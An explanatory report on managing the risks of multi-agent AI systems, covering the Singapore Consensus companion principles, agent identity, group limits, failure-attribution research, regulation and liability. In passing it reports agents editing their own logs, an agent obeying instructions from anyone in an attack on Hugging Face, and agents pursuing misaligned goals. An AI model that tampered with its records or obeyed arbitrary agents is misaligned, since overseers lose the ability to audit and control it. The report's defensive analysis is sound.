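*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July 2026, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. It draws on official guidance, research and developers' own documents, and sets out ten principles:

1. Least privilege: an agent has only the access its current task requires.
2. Traceable identity: others can establish which agent acted, and for whom.
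3. Auditability: investigators can reconstruct what the agent did.
4. Validated deployment: an agent must pass tests suited to its autonomy and its setting before release.
5. Adversarial resilience: the system can withstand, detect and recover from attacks.
6. Multi-agent stability: the system can withstand failures that arise from interaction.
7. Runtime assurance: continuous checks show whether the agent still behaves as it did when it was approved.
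8. Interruptibility: people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse the agent's actions, and it cannot tamper with the controls.
9. Legibility: people can understand why the agent acted as it did.
10. Human oversight: people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to risk.

Principle 6 covers coordination failures, feedback loops and cascades. Under it, developers, who build the agents, should set rules for how agents delegate work and share information. They should also work out how an error could pass between agents, build up over time, reach several agents through a shared component or feed back on itself. Deployers, the organisations that use the agents, should follow the developers' rules and test the agents together, even if each has passed its own tests. Where several deployments share a model or tool, the companies involved should test across them.

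The companion report gives examples of controls already in use. Anthropic's service for running agents limits how many levels of helper agents there can be and how many agents can work at once. If each agent could start five helpers, two levels would allow up to 31 agents, including the first, and four levels up to 781. Tencent Cloud runs each agent on its own operating system kernel so that a failure in one cannot spread to others on the same machine. OWASP recommends capping in advance how much damage one fault can do.

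These examples show that companies can build such controls, but not how many failures the controls prevent. The companion report describes its findings as exploratory and lists multi-agent security among the areas with the most open problems. Companies may be unwilling to test their agents against a competitor's because that could reveal commercial secrets. The report also leaves out agents that work as engineered but pursue misaligned goals, so its principles address only part of what happened in the attack on Hugging Face.

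### Tracing an action to a principal

An agent that logs in with its principal's password looks like the principal to everyone else. The companion report favours giving each agent its own credentials, which expire and record whom it acts for and what it may do. A supplier could then check that an order came from a particular firm's agent and that the firm had authorised the amount.

Logs should record what the agent read, which tools it used and with what settings, and what happened as a result. When agents delegate to one another, whoever runs the coordinator should make sure their records fit together. The agents must not be able to edit these records, as some did in July 2026.

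Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud already offer identities for agents, so the approach is practical, but it has drawbacks. Logs may contain customers' private data, which makes them worth stealing. Some systems create and delete helper agents too quickly for permanent credentials to work, so each helper needs a temporary one. Tracing every agent to a principal would also make it harder for people to use agents anonymously, even for something as private as looking up a medical condition.

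### Limiting what a group can do

Knowing who sent a message helps little if an agent will take instructions from anyone, as happened in the Hugging Face attack. A safer rule lets an agent pass on only the authority it has received.

Ma and colleagues tested a version of this rule on their simulation in which restricted information leaked through a specialist agent. The repaired system tagged each request with the permissions of the person who made it. In 20 new runs, no restricted information leaked, and the agents still completed the task every time. This is the most direct evidence for any of the measures discussed here, although it comes from a single simulated workflow. In real use, agents will probably refuse some legitimate requests because someone forgot to record a permission.

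Using different models is meant to prevent all the agents from making the same mistake. The evidence that this works is weaker, because models from different companies share many errors. Mixing models can also create new security weaknesses, and it makes testing harder. If a firm can choose among three models for each of four roles, there are 81 possible combinations. Before paying for a second supplier, the firm should measure how often the two suppliers' models fail on the same cases.

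Limits on a whole group of agents can work like trading halts. During the flash crash of 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the affected futures contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. A firm could freeze all its purchasing agents when their combined spending in an hour passes a set amount. If 20 agents can each spend £500 a day, a shared fault could cost £10,000 in a day. A group limit could stop them all once they had spent £2,000 within an hour, until a person restarted them.

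In the repaired compensation workflow, Ma and colleagues found no payments above the shared limit in 20 runs. The evidence on sudden halts comes from financial markets, where they have sometimes backfired. China dropped its market-wide halt after four trading days in January 2016, partly because investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped. A halt can also block a legitimate surge in orders or leave work half done, such as a trip booked with flights but no hotel. An attacker might trigger one on purpose. The companion report describes a gentler approach from IBM that first slows an agent's use of tools, then cuts off sensitive resources, and shuts the agent down only in critical cases.

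### Finding the agent and step responsible

Suppose the firm in the earlier example, which lost £18,000 to a false invoice, wants compensation. One company developed the model, another built the agents, a third supplied the email tool, and the firm itself set the payment agent's spending limit. Each company may have only part of the record of what happened, and each can point to something that another did wrong.

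Some harms have no wrong step to find, as when permitted payments add up to more than the organisation allows.

In other cases there is an error, and researchers have tried to automate the search for it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested whether a language model could identify the responsible agent and step from the record of a failed run. Researchers usually look for the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed.

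Finding where an error began requires checking how agents used information as well as tracing where it came from. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. A log would show that the answer depended on the program's output, but someone would still have to compare the two to see where the error began. Guo and colleagues found that adding checks on how agents used their sources, rather than relying only on a map of where information came from, raised the share of faulty steps they identified by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

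Three recent methods show how well this works at present:

- Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, map how each suspicious step affected later ones, then ask a model which error was decisive.
- Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, start from the final result and follow handoffs and repeated details backwards, so that the model reads only the relevant steps in full.
- Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, train a small program on failures that already have labels.

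| Failed runs | Average steps per run | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 184 natural failures | About 22 | Deng and colleagues | 53% |
| 218 natural failures | About 27 | Duan and colleagues | 27% |
| 1,140 long runs | 156 | Luo and colleagues | 24% |
| 6,257 runs with an inserted error | About 6 | Duan and colleagues | 91% |

Finding the right agent is easier. Deng and colleagues found it in 72 percent of their 184 runs, and Luo and colleagues found it in about half of the long ones.

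The 91 percent figure is weak evidence about real incidents. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, the developers of that collection took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept those that then failed. Real failures often contain several errors. The runs with inserted errors were also much shorter than real failed runs, and Duan and colleagues had far more of them to train on. Guo and colleagues found that in 636 of 811 runs from one agent system, the inserted error could be located by comparing two records of the same instructions, because it was the only entry that didn't match. They removed the second record before testing their own method.

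A stronger model does not necessarily solve the problem. Luo and colleagues found the exact step in about 46 percent of the 184 natural failures with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 47 percent with the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash.

People also disagree about which steps caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three people marked the steps they thought were responsible. All three agreed on only 16 percent of the marked steps, and 56 percent were marked by just one person. An attribution method's score therefore depends partly on whose judgement counts as correct.

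These methods are still useful for repairs, where a wrong guess wastes some of an engineer's time. When Deng and colleagues used their diagnoses to improve an agent's written instructions, its accuracy on later tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points more than with the standard way of learning from past runs. But the methods are not reliable enough to decide who should pay compensation. In long runs, Luo and colleagues' method would pick the wrong step about three times in four. Even correctly identifying an agent's mistake would not show whether a company had been careless in letting that agent spend the money.

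### Duties and advice

Most official texts about agents are advice. The main exception is the EU AI Act, whose duties depend on what a system is used for. The companion report compares these texts:

| Text | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | Minimal access, agent identity, human approval and checks after deployment | Advice |
| Work by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Standards for agents, including identity and security | Advice, partly still in preparation |
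| EU AI Act | Logs, transparency, human oversight and monitoring | Binding for systems classed as high-risk |
| *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (May 2026), by cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand | Security, including cascading failures | Advice |

Singapore's framework is the most specific about agents. It advises organisations to require human approval when the stakes are high, when an action is irreversible, when an agent behaves unusually or when the user has set a boundary. It also recommends an identity system that establishes who is accountable for each agent.

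NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026. A related request for public comment treated threats between agents as a separate area of risk, and NIST plans further guidance on them. Its standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must record events automatically, and the people overseeing them must be able to interrupt them, for example with a stop button. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, while one that moves a dentist's appointment would not. The Act takes effect in stages, so a particular duty may not apply yet. These rules cover AI systems generally, and a firm could meet them for each of its agents without testing the agents together.

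Advice can still have legal consequences, because a court deciding whether a firm took reasonable care may compare the firm's conduct with published guidance.

### Developer, deployer or user?

The case for making developers liable is that they know most about the model and can fix a fault for every customer at once. The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes this approach for software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People who suffer injury or certain other kinds of damage from a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive would not help the firm that lost £18,000, because it does not cover a company's purely financial losses. Developers can object that they don't decide which bank accounts an agent can use.

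Deployers do decide that, and they profit from using the agent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong fare information that its website chatbot had given a customer, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that makes a harmful booking. But a deployer often cannot inspect the model, and a small firm may have no power to negotiate its contract with the developer.

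The case for making users liable is strongest when they ask for something harmful or switch off a safeguard, and weak when they make an ordinary request and see only the agent's final message. A user who installs an agent on a home computer and gives it access to a mailbox is also a deployer.

Another option is to let the victim claim the full amount from any company that contributed, and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves. The victim would not have to prove which step caused the harm. But the richest company may have to pay for mistakes that were mostly someone else's. Insurance could spread the cost, but according to the companion report, methods for pricing agents' failures and assigning responsibility for them are still at an early stage.

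When an agent harms an outsider, the deployer is probably the best first target for a claim, because it chose the agent's permissions and the victim can usually identify it. The deployer should then be able to recover money from a developer whose product was at fault. To do that, the deployer needs the developer's logs and test results, which developers seldom publish.
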